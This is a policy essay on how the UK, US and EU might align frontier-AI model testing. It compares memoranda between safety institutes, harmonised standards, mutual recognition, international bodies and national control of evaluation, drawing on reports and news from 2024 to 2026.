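The most obvious advantage of a memorandum is speed. The US Department of Commerce said the April 2024 partnership would take effect immediately. The UK government used a memorandum again in May 2026 for its agreement with Australia, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the technology and its risks were moving fast. If officials spent three years negotiating a treaty on test methods, those methods could be designed for models that few people still used.

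An agreement that is signed quickly may still take a long time to produce results. The network first met in November 2024 and completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, 20 months later. The document covers automated evaluations, but members still have to agree on how to test agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Two institutes should be able to move faster than the network's ten members, but they would face many of the same technical problems.

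Those problems are also why supporters want a text that is easy to revise. After their meeting in late 2025, network members listed eight points of consensus and five open questions, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced in the US. Some of the agreed points are basic, such as the need to decide what an evaluation is for before running it. The open questions were more difficult:

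- whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when money, staff and time are short
- what to publish and what to withhold
- how flexible a report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model

By July 2026 the French, Canadian and Singaporean institutes had each published a paper on one of these questions. UK AI Security Institute staff report that the Canadian institute argued for maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive details such as dangerous biological test questions. None of the papers settled its question for the network. A legislature that wrote detailed test methods into law now would probably have to amend them soon, whereas two institutes can change a working document whenever their staff agree.

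An MOU on methods also doesn't require similar laws. In their November 2026 statement, the UK and EU leaders spoke of cooperating on science and technology "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", according to ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*. UK AISI and the AI Office could agree on how to count refusals, or on how many attempts to give a model, without limiting that autonomy.

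Trust between staff is harder to measure but probably matters a great deal. An institute will share private test questions more readily with people its staff have worked with. The UK government expects staff exchanges with Australia to strengthen day-to-day collaboration. No one has published evidence that exchanges between these institutes have changed how they test models.

### Four levels of cooperation

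Supporters of methods first do not want the institutes to do everything together. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief published in Oxford that March, worked out how closely UK AISI and the AI Office should cooperate on different tasks. They distinguish four levels:

- **Collaboration** means working on a problem as a joint team. It suits urgent tasks that neither institute can manage alone and that involve little sensitive information.
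- **Coordination** means that each institute adapts its work to the other's, so that results are compatible and less work overlaps. It suits tasks where the institutes have complementary skills and the security risks are low.
- **Communication** means sharing information without expecting the other side to change anything. It suits tasks where both benefit from the same body of evidence.
- **Separation** means working independently, because information is sensitive, priorities differ, or cooperation would cost more than it is worth.

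The table applies these levels to four tasks. The first three rows condense the brief's suggestions. The last row covers enforcement, for which the brief has no row. It follows from the brief's conditions for separation and its comparison of the two bodies, in which only the AI Office investigates infringements.

| Task | Collaboration | Coordination | Communication | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
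| Developing tests | Design tests together for released models | Accredit test developers in a consistent way | Share methods and tools | Tests that need very sensitive information or access |
| Testing a model | Test released models together | Decide who evaluates which systems | Share evaluation tools | Tests that use sensitive information or access |
| Sharing incident reports | Build a common register | Align definitions and reporting formats | Pass on reports made at home | Very sensitive cases, such as security breaches at AI companies |
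| Enforcement | — | — | — | The AI Office alone |

Thurnherr and colleagues see developing, running and interpreting tests mainly as a matter for coordination, and suggest starting with a specific MOU between UK AISI and the AI Office. They propose that UK AISI could lead on new methods, frontier capabilities and open-source software, while the AI Office could work on standard frameworks, fit evaluations into regulation and support independent test developers. They warn that this division fails if one side's results are of little use outside its own jurisdiction. The AI Office, for instance, would be relying on tests designed around British priorities, and would need some say over what UK AISI built.

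The table limits joint model testing to models already on the market. Elsewhere in the brief, Thurnherr and colleagues cite UK AISI's joint pre-deployment evaluations with the US, Japan and Singapore as precedents, but they also list pre-deployment tests of national security threats as an example of work that may need to stay separate. This restricts cooperation before release, when findings are most useful because the developer can still fix the model. Shared methods would partly make up for that, because the two bodies could run the same test separately, keep the transcripts to themselves, and still know that their conclusions were comparable.

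Thurnherr and colleagues argue that incident reports call for communication because the two bodies may define "incident" differently. They therefore suggest including a guide to interpretation with the reports. The AI Office would probably have more to offer here than UK AISI, because the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, while no British law gives UK AISI the right to receive such reports.

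Enforcement has become the most sensitive of the four tasks since the brief came out. In March 2025 the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation or filled the post of lead scientific adviser, and it would not have enforcement powers for more than a year. Araujo and colleagues had already asked how information would flow between a research institute and one housed within a regulator. Methods are easier to share than findings about a named company. UK AISI could give the Office a test for chemical or biological risks, and the Office could run it under its own powers without using UK AISI's confidential results for any developer.

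### When the tests match and the laws do not

The main objection to starting with methods is that shared methods need not lead to shared requirements. Even with a common test, a developer would have to satisfy three sets of officials. Much of the burden companies complain about comes from differences in law, which an agreement between institutes can't remove.

CSIS replies that requirements don't have to match. It compares shared definitions to a common measuring stick, on which each government can choose its own level according to how much risk it will accept. The EU might then demand stronger safeguards than the US, but a company could use one set of results to see whether it met the requirements in each market.

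This is a good answer as far as comparing results goes. It also fits how governments behave, since they rarely give up the right to decide which risks are acceptable. But CSIS's example of such a scale, the car industry, is an awkward one. The US and the EU have used different crash tests and approval rules for decades, and manufacturers often have to modify a car before selling it in the other market. Engineers in both places know how to measure a crash, but that knowledge alone hasn't produced a common scale.

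Supporters also expect methods to shape law over time. Belfield predicts that cooperation will create its own pressure to harmonise standards. CSIS noted that the AI Office might draw on the network's work in preparing its Code of Practice for the most advanced models, if it judged that work mature enough. CSIS saw this as a reason for the US to take part, because almost all the companies affected were American. But the Code was due on 2 May 2025, 14 months before the network finished its first best-practice document, so the AI Office had to settle the first version without an agreed method from the institutes. It can still use the document when it revises the Code.

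## The case for formal standards and mutual recognition

Critics of the memoranda conclude from that timing that governments will only align their tests once a matching result has legal consequences. The AI Office had a legal deadline for its Code and published it in July 2025, about two months late. The institutes had no deadline and took a year longer to produce a non-binding document. If UK AISI and CAISI agreed on a hacking test today, no regulator would have to accept the result, so a developer would gain little by asking for it.

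At the June 2026 G7 summit in Evian, France, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would work with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the G7 should accept the offer only if governments and civil society take part and the rules are enforceable. It says that under voluntary compliance the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Most of the standards it wants concern market behaviour, such as access to computing power, so it supports making standards legally binding in general more than it supports any particular safety test.

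Commission president Ursula von der Leyen compared AI models to aircraft at the same summit. CNA's *In US, EU mutual interest for Europe to use best AI models* quotes her as saying, "We test planes before flying them," and reports that she said the EU and US led the world in aviation safety and could show the way in AI too. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ ζητά κοινή γραμμή με τις ΗΠΑ* (2026) reports that she also wanted G7 countries to exchange information and cooperate through independent bodies that would assess models before they reached the market.

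Her comparison implies stricter rules than EU law provides. An authority must certify a new airliner's design against detailed requirements before the aircraft can enter passenger service. The developer of a frontier model has to assess and document the model's risks, but doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. Aircraft designs also change slowly, and manufacturers need approval for significant changes, whereas a developer may update a model several times a year.

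The G7 leaders agreed at Evian to "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies", according to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. People who want binding rules see this as one more statement of intent, and would give it legal force through European harmonised standards, mutual recognition agreements or a new international body.

### Harmonised standards

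A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests in support of a law. Companies may ignore it, but those that follow it get a legal benefit. The process has five steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard, naming the legal requirements it should cover and a deadline.
2. CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies, give the work to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Experts from companies, universities and public bodies write a draft there.
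3. The national bodies collect comments, the committee revises the draft, and the national bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the text against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Anyone who follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

The presumption of conformity gives developers a kind of certainty that no MOU can, because it shifts the burden of proof to the authority. If a company has followed the standard, an authority that suspects a breach has to show why that was not enough. Otherwise, the company has to persuade the authority that its own methods satisfy the law.

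The Code of Practice doesn't create a presumption of compliance either, although Martino Lena describes it as doing so. Under the AI Act, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard gives them the formal presumption.

That standard is a long way off. The Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it, and in October 2025 they shortened their procedures to try to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The EU has also postponed many of the duties that the standards were meant to support. The Act originally required one of them, an assessment of how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, from August 2026. It now applies from 2 December 2027, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

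The Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the evaluation of frontier models. The Commission would need to make another request for that. If it did so in January 2027 and the work took as long as CEN and CENELEC planned for the first batch, the standards would arrive in the second half of 2030. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which would be faster. These would carry the same presumption of conformity, but foreign experts would have less say in them.

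The UK's national body, the British Standards Institution (BSI), stayed in CEN and CENELEC after Brexit, so its experts can help draft European AI standards. Since 2022, however, EU law has allowed only national bodies from the EU and the other European Economic Area countries to decide whether to adopt a standard that the Commission has requested. The US has no national body in CEN or CENELEC, so American experts contribute mainly through the global organisations ISO and IEC, which run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42.

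CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that let them adopt a global standard as a European one. This would be the simplest way to align the UK, the US and the EU, because experts from all three could write a single text that the EU could attach to its law. Doing this for AI has proved difficult. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work but largely leaves the objectives to the organisation. The AI Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so JTC 21 has been writing a separate standard on quality management.

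### What the institutes could contribute

ISO and IEC know how to write standards, but many of their members lack deep expertise in AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) therefore proposes three models for involving the institutes. It rates each model by how quickly it could respond to new technology, how legitimate other countries would consider it, and how much technical expertise it would have.

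| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global, through ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

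The UK, the US and the EU all signed the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety, along with eight other countries. That makes the first model the most useful for aligning the three. Fort expects a small group with similar values to agree on standards quickly and revise them regularly. The group could later submit them to SC 42, which would give them some of the legitimacy they would otherwise lack. But she says that UK AISI and most of the other institutes would need wider mandates and more staff. Her plan also assumes that the governments think alike, which looks like a weaker assumption now that the US government opposes international rules for AI.

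The model that includes China is mainly meant to build trust between the two leading AI powers. Fort suggests that the US institute might have to negotiate alone with a Chinese body, because China could be reluctant to join a forum full of American allies. The UK and the EU would then have no part in writing the standard, though they might later have to decide whether to adopt it.

In ISO, each country has one representative, usually its national standards body, so UK AISI could advise the BSI or supply an expert but could not vote. The EU is not a member of SC 42. Fort counted 39 participating countries in August 2024, with 31 AI standards published and 35 in development. She regards speed as this approach's main weakness, partly because ISO and IEC typically revise a standard only every five years. Her example of a suitable standard, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a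 model), is also questionable, because she cites a NIST plan that lists it among topics that still need basic research.

She sees the models as complementary. A method could start with a few institutes, go to SC 42, and then become a European standard, gaining legal weight along the way. But each stage would add months or years.

### Mutual recognition

A mutual recognition agreement can work without a common standard. When the EU and the US signed theirs in 1998, neither changed its product rules. An American laboratory could apply to US authorities to test radio equipment for the European market. If they found it competent to test against EU rules and designated it, the EU accepted its certificates as if a European laboratory had issued them. European laboratories could test against American rules in the same way. NIST, now CAISI's parent agency, designated the US laboratories for telecommunications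 equipment.

This precedent is attractive because it lets a government trust a foreign laboratory to test properly without agreeing with the laboratory's government about what the law should require. Debates about AI often conflate the two. An American evaluator could test a model against European requirements, and the AI Office could accept the report while the US kept its own policy.

The agreement's record is mixed, however. It covered six sectors. The part on telecommunications worked, but the part on medical devices never came fully into operation, and the part on inspections of medicine factories was mostly unused until the two sides rewrote it in 2017. A binding text did not guarantee that regulators would trust each other's work.

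Aviation, von der Leyen's example, has gone further. Under an agreement that took effect in 2011, the EU and US aviation authorities rely on much of each other's certification work. When one has certified an aircraft, the other focuses on the points that matter most to it instead of starting again. The arrangement came under strain after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The US authority, which had delegated part of its certification work to Boeing, let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. The European authority did its own review and waited until January 2021 to do the same.

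A regulator that accepts another country's report on an AI system also accepts that country's judgment about how much testing to leave to the developer. After a serious incident, the regulator would want to test the system itself, so any agreement would need a clause allowing either side to suspend recognition and retest.

Frontier models raise a further difficulty, because the EU has legal duties to test them against and the UK and the US have few. Article 39 of the AI Act lets an assessment body from a country that has an agreement with the EU do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that certifies products under EU law, if it meets the same or equivalent requirements. But notified bodies assess high-risk systems, not frontier models. Even with such an agreement, UK AISI could not use Article 39 to have its frontier evaluations accepted by the EU. The EU would have to amend the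 Act or find another legal basis.

It is also unclear what the US could offer in return. In 1998 the US and the EU each had product rules that the other's exporters needed to satisfy, so both gained from mutual recognition. With frontier models, American developers would gain easier access to Europe, but European developers would have no federal certificate to obtain. The UK would have the same problem. It signed a successor to the 1998 agreement with the US in 2019, but its trade agreement with the EU contains no general recognition of product testing, so it would have less to build on with the EU.

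### An international body

Some governments would put testing or standards under a body they create themselves. In September 2026 several news outlets reported that Finland, Norway and other countries wanted an international organisation to oversee AI, an initiative named the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) describes a joint appeal by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Its account matches the three demands in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September.

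The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability levels.

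Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. However, IAEA inspectors rely on binding agreements with the countries they visit, whereas in the text the leaders only ask others to explore an institution. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that the leaders have not created an agency, set any thresholds or made testing compulsory.

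The 22 leaders who signed at the launch included von der Leyen but not the leaders of Britain, France, the US or China. The day after publication, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Of the UK, the US and the EU, whose tests this would align, only the EU had backed the idea.

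France presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, with support from six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They promised to follow common technical standards, and the companies agreed to some independent testing. The US government, Google and Meta did not sign, and Nichols notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part in the meeting and offered UK AISI's expertise. He also wants to put AI at the forefront of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and advance international standards there, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

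Canada has made a third proposal, for a "technology stability board". Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. In early December he still would not say whether it would definitely go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Canada has modelled the proposal on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Those recommendations are not legally binding, so a similar board would have no more legal force than an MOU, though it would have permanent staff and regular meetings.

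Finance also offers stronger precedents. Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force, whose standards against money laundering have real effect because markets shun the countries it blacklists, and to the Basel capital rules for banks, which national regulators enforce. (Brookings says the G7 created the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis, but central bank governors set it up in 1974.) In both cases an international group writes the standards without a treaty, and national authorities or markets punish those who ignore them. This is probably the most realistic way to give AI testing standards legal effect, because it doesn't require US Senate approval.

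An AI body would still need something comparable to a blacklist, and Belfield proposes using access to computer chips. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. He thinks this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three firms, while each kind of equipment controlled by nuclear suppliers has between six and 59 manufacturers. But the US controls much of the chip supply chain, so his plan depends on the government least interested in an international agency. The plan would also be much less useful if developers learned to build frontier models with far less computing power.

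The European Commission is still trying to work with the US. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, it renewed its push for a global agreement after Trump's party lost control of both chambers of Congress in November. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress was an opportunity but would take time.

### What one report would satisfy

The practical value of legal alignment is clearest from a developer's side. Suppose a Californian company with several billion dollars in revenue has signed the EU Code and trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ computing operations. In March it pays an outside firm to test whether a near-final version can find and exploit software flaws, and the firm writes a detailed report. The company then trains the model for two more weeks, adds safeguards, and releases it in May in the US, the UK and the EU.

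**European Union.** The report would be most useful here. The Code requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk from their most advanced models, including cyber offence. It also generally requires outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The company could include the firm's findings in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office around the time of release. It would still have to cover the other three risks, describe the safeguards it added after March, and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Office could also test the model itself if it decided that the documents left doubts.

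**US federal government.** No federal law requires the report. The company could give it to CAISI under a voluntary agreement, and CAISI's staff might use it to decide what to test. The report could not replace the classified assessment of hacking ability, whose threshold the outside firm may not know.

California requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a new model, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. The report would supply part of that summary, but perhaps less than the company expects. For cyberattacks, California's definition of catastrophic risk covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A test of how much the model helps a human hacker would be highly relevant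 to EU regulators, but it would not show whether the model could carry out such an attack without that oversight.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so much of the same summary should serve for both. The laws still differ in places. For example, New York generally gives a developer 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives 15 days. Illinois has its own law, and the company would have to compare the report with that law separately.

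The UK has no legal requirement that the report would satisfy. UK AISI would probably read it and ask for access to the model, but the company could refuse. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

So the report would contribute to several filings and complete none of them. For one report to serve in all three places, five things would have to match:

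| What has to match | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | California and New York: above 10²⁶; classified assessment: set by the director of the National Security Agency | None in law |
| Test | The provider chooses, but must use state-of-the-art methods | States: the developer's own framework; CAISI: its own tests | UK AISI's own tests |
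| Evaluator's independence | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | California: disclose how far outsiders took part; federal tests: government staff | UK AISI |
| Model version | The version on the market, with updates after material changes | California: each new or substantially modified model; federal tests: the version handed over | Whatever the developer provides |
| Date | Around release, then at least every six months for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions | California: by release; classified assessment: up to 30 days before a first release to selected partners | No fixed date |

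Legislators could align the compute thresholds fairly easily on paper by choosing the same number. At present, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's strictest duties but outside the frontier laws in California and New York. But training compute only determines which models need testing. Governments would also have to agree on how good at hacking a model can be before someone has to act, and they don't yet share a vocabulary for this. The Atlantic Council finds no consensus on how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" or "general purpose" one, or on what counts as red-teaming (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses).

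The report would need to record the software, the number of attempts and the marking rule so that another institute could run the same test.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays it, and the outside firm in this example works for the company it is evaluating. In product certification, the manufacturer usually pays the laboratory too, but an accreditation body supervises the laboratory. Frontier evaluators have no equivalent supervisor that all three sides accept. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers argue that the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and the use of computing power.

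The biggest problem in this example is that the firm tested one version of the model in March and the developer released another in May. Two weeks of extra training could have made the model better at hacking, and the new safeguards could have made that ability harder to access. A common rule would have to specify which changes make a report out of date. It could require the developer to identify the exact version tested, list every later change, and rerun a short set of tests if training continued. The UK, the US and the EU could agree on such a rule without settling any of their larger policy differences.

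### Would a formal standard fix the wrong test?

Tests go out of date quickly, so formal standards may be too slow for this field. The presumption of conformity would make the problem worse. If a company passed an outdated hacking test named in a harmonised standard, the law would still presume that it had met the requirement the test covered, until the Commission withdrew or restricted the reference to that standard. An MOU does less harm when its methods go out of date, because it creates no such presumption.

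Supporters of formal standards answer that a standard can specify how to conduct an evaluation and what to report without naming any test. Laboratories around the world already work under one such standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to use competent staff, validate their methods, keep records and assess the uncertainty of their results, but doesn't prescribe what they measure. A similar standard for AI evaluators could require them to name the model version, describe their efforts to bring out its best performance, and disclose who paid them. The institutes could then change the tests every few months without revising the standard.

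This would answer most of the objection, because the general steps of a good evaluation change more slowly than the questions and include most of what the one-report example needs. The institutes would keep a current list of tests under an MOU, and the standards bodies would set the rules, in the standard, for anyone who runs them.

Martino Lena would go further towards disclosure. She thinks it is overly optimistic to ask regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. She would have the AI Office keep a public list of the decisions developers make that science alone can't settle, such as when to stop testing or how to count refusals. Developers would have to explain their choices, and the Office could compare them across companies and challenge the ones it found weak. A reporting standard could include such a list without requiring particular choices.

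But a process standard gives regulators less than supporters of legal force usually promise. It would assure the AI Office only that an American laboratory had done its work properly and described it honestly. Mutual recognition works in product safety because the law specifies what a laboratory has to test for. A standard that specifies neither the test nor the passing mark can make reports easier to reuse, but regulators in each jurisdiction would still have to judge the results themselves.

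## The case for keeping evaluation national

Regulators who have to judge test results themselves may reasonably want to choose the tests too. People who would keep evaluation national give four reasons: secrecy, innovation, control over their own law, and the value of having several different tests. They often combine these reasons, although each rules out a different kind of cooperation. For example, someone worried about secrecy can still accept a shared test built on public chemistry questions, while someone who values different tests might object to that but not to a treaty.

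### Secrecy

Some of the most dangerous capabilities are hard to test without secret knowledge. An evaluator testing whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon has to know which answers are right, so the marking guide contains some of the information needed to build one. Hacking tests raise the same problem if they use software flaws that an intelligence agency has found and kept secret. The passing mark is also sensitive, because an adversary who knew it could guess what a government thinks it can defend against.

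CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Officials from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. A model without safeguards is more useful to a thief than the public version, and each additional institute with access is another place it could be stolen from.

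Governments use these tests for more than safety. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reasons that risks in American models probably preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. It tells CAISI to compare American and adversary systems and to look for backdoors in foreign ones. Such findings are a form of intelligence, which governments don't share automatically, even with allies.

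The best reply to the secrecy argument is that only part of the work is secret. CAISI's task is to lead unclassified evaluations, and it could agree on scoring rules with UK AISI while each kept its test questions secret. The UK and the US could share classified work through Five Eyes channels, which are closed to the EU's AI Office, so the argument is much stronger against full US cooperation with the EU than with the UK.

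### Innovation and the White House accord

The US administration's main objection to international regulation is that it would slow American developers down. Most of the leading developers outside China are American, so they would bear most of the burden of an international rule, while a government with no frontier developer of its own could make the rule stricter with little harm to itself. A rule agreed by many countries would also be hard to repeal, and Chinese companies might ignore it in the meantime.

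In the statement that created CAISI, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". His department also told CAISI to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". In the Action Plan, the White House said too many international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G7, had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a summit in India that countries should firmly reject global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

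The administration's alternative is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarises the one-page text in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to have:

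- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports

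*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Auditors working for Google and OpenAI could therefore use different tests, and their results might not be comparable even within the US.

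The companies did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they do, six businesses may settle questions about testing that the institutes have worked on for two years, and the institutes would have to decide whether to follow the companies' answers. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. In the text the administration prefers, the signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law over time, so self-policing could be temporary. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that contains many of the same principles.

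A weakness in the innovation argument is that American companies can't avoid foreign rules just because their government stays out of the discussion. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act applies to providers outside the EU when people use their systems' outputs inside it. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84* said the Action Plan would not protect US companies from regulation abroad. If CAISI declines to discuss test methods with the AI Office, American developers will still face the Office's tests, but their government will have had less influence over those tests.

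The administration's own argument against differing state laws also supports harmonisation between countries. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes an order of December 2025 as protecting innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" caused by those laws. If differences between the laws of California and Illinois are costly, differences between US and EU rules are too. Officials could answer that they want one light set of rules, and that agreeing with the EU would mean one heavy set. Although that is a fair reason to refuse a common law, it hardly applies to a common way of counting attempts, which adds no duty for anyone.

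### The dialogue with China

The US administration has been willing to discuss AI risks with China, its main rival. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. He said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

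Trump and Xi Jinping went further in Washington in September, when they set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". Trump showed no sign of wanting regulation to follow. Before the summit he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

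In November Bessent also said that the US and China expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. This undercuts the broad versions of both the secrecy and the innovation arguments. If American officials can discuss pre-deployment evaluation with Beijing without giving away secrets or slowing their companies, they can presumably do so with Brussels.

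Bessent was only describing an expectation, though, so it would be easy to make too much of this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told CNBC they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, not how anyone tests a model. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

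Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, the US and Chinese governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The US has such requirements only in state law. Even a simple hotline between capitals may therefore require some domestic regulation.

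The US might also find it easier to discuss testing with China than with the EU. The leading American developers mostly don't sell their models in China, so exchanging testing practices with Chinese officials puts little of their business at risk. They do sell in the EU, where a weakness discussed in a technical meeting could later be used in an enforcement case unless the AI Office limited its exchanges with CAISI to methods.

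### Control over one's own law

Europeans have their own reasons for keeping control of evaluation. An elected parliament passed the AI Act, and officials shouldn't be able to weaken it by agreeing on an easier test with a foreign agency. In August 2025, when Trump threatened tariffs against countries with digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory.

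The choice of tests can weaken a law without anyone amending it, because it determines which harms evaluators look for. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical threats, while the EU's Code of Practice also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. If CAISI and the EU's AI Office agreed to test only for the risks they both prioritise, their common test would omit two of the Code's four risks.

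European governments may also doubt that the US would keep to a shared approach. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* describes worries among European leaders that any part of US policy could change as part of a deal with China. It calls a grand transatlantic agreement on AI unfeasible for now and recommends smaller steps, such as regular policy talks and joint risk assessments. Its main subject is export controls on chips, but an AI Office that relied on American tests would have the same problem if CAISI's priorities changed.

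The UK wants room to differ from both the US and the EU. It insisted on its regulatory autonomy in the November summit statement with the EU, and it has no frontier AI law to align with anyone else's. That leaves it free to offer developers a lighter regime than the EU's while doing more testing than the US. In February 2025 it also declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

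Sharing a method takes away less of this freedom than its defenders fear. The AI Office could use a common hacking test, set its own passing mark, and still run its own tests for manipulation. The EU has also shown that it can change its law by its own process. The European Parliament voted by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for the delay to the rules on high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Autonomy would be at risk if the parties agreed that one test was enough, but they can state in the memorandum that further tests may be needed.

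### Different tests catch different failures

The last argument, which is the least political and may be the hardest to answer, is that institutes using separate tests are less likely to all miss the same danger. Suppose three institutes each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2³), but if the errors come from a flaw in a test they share, it is 20%. For example, a shared scoring program that counted refusals as failures to perform the task would make the same model look harmless in London, Washington and Brussels.

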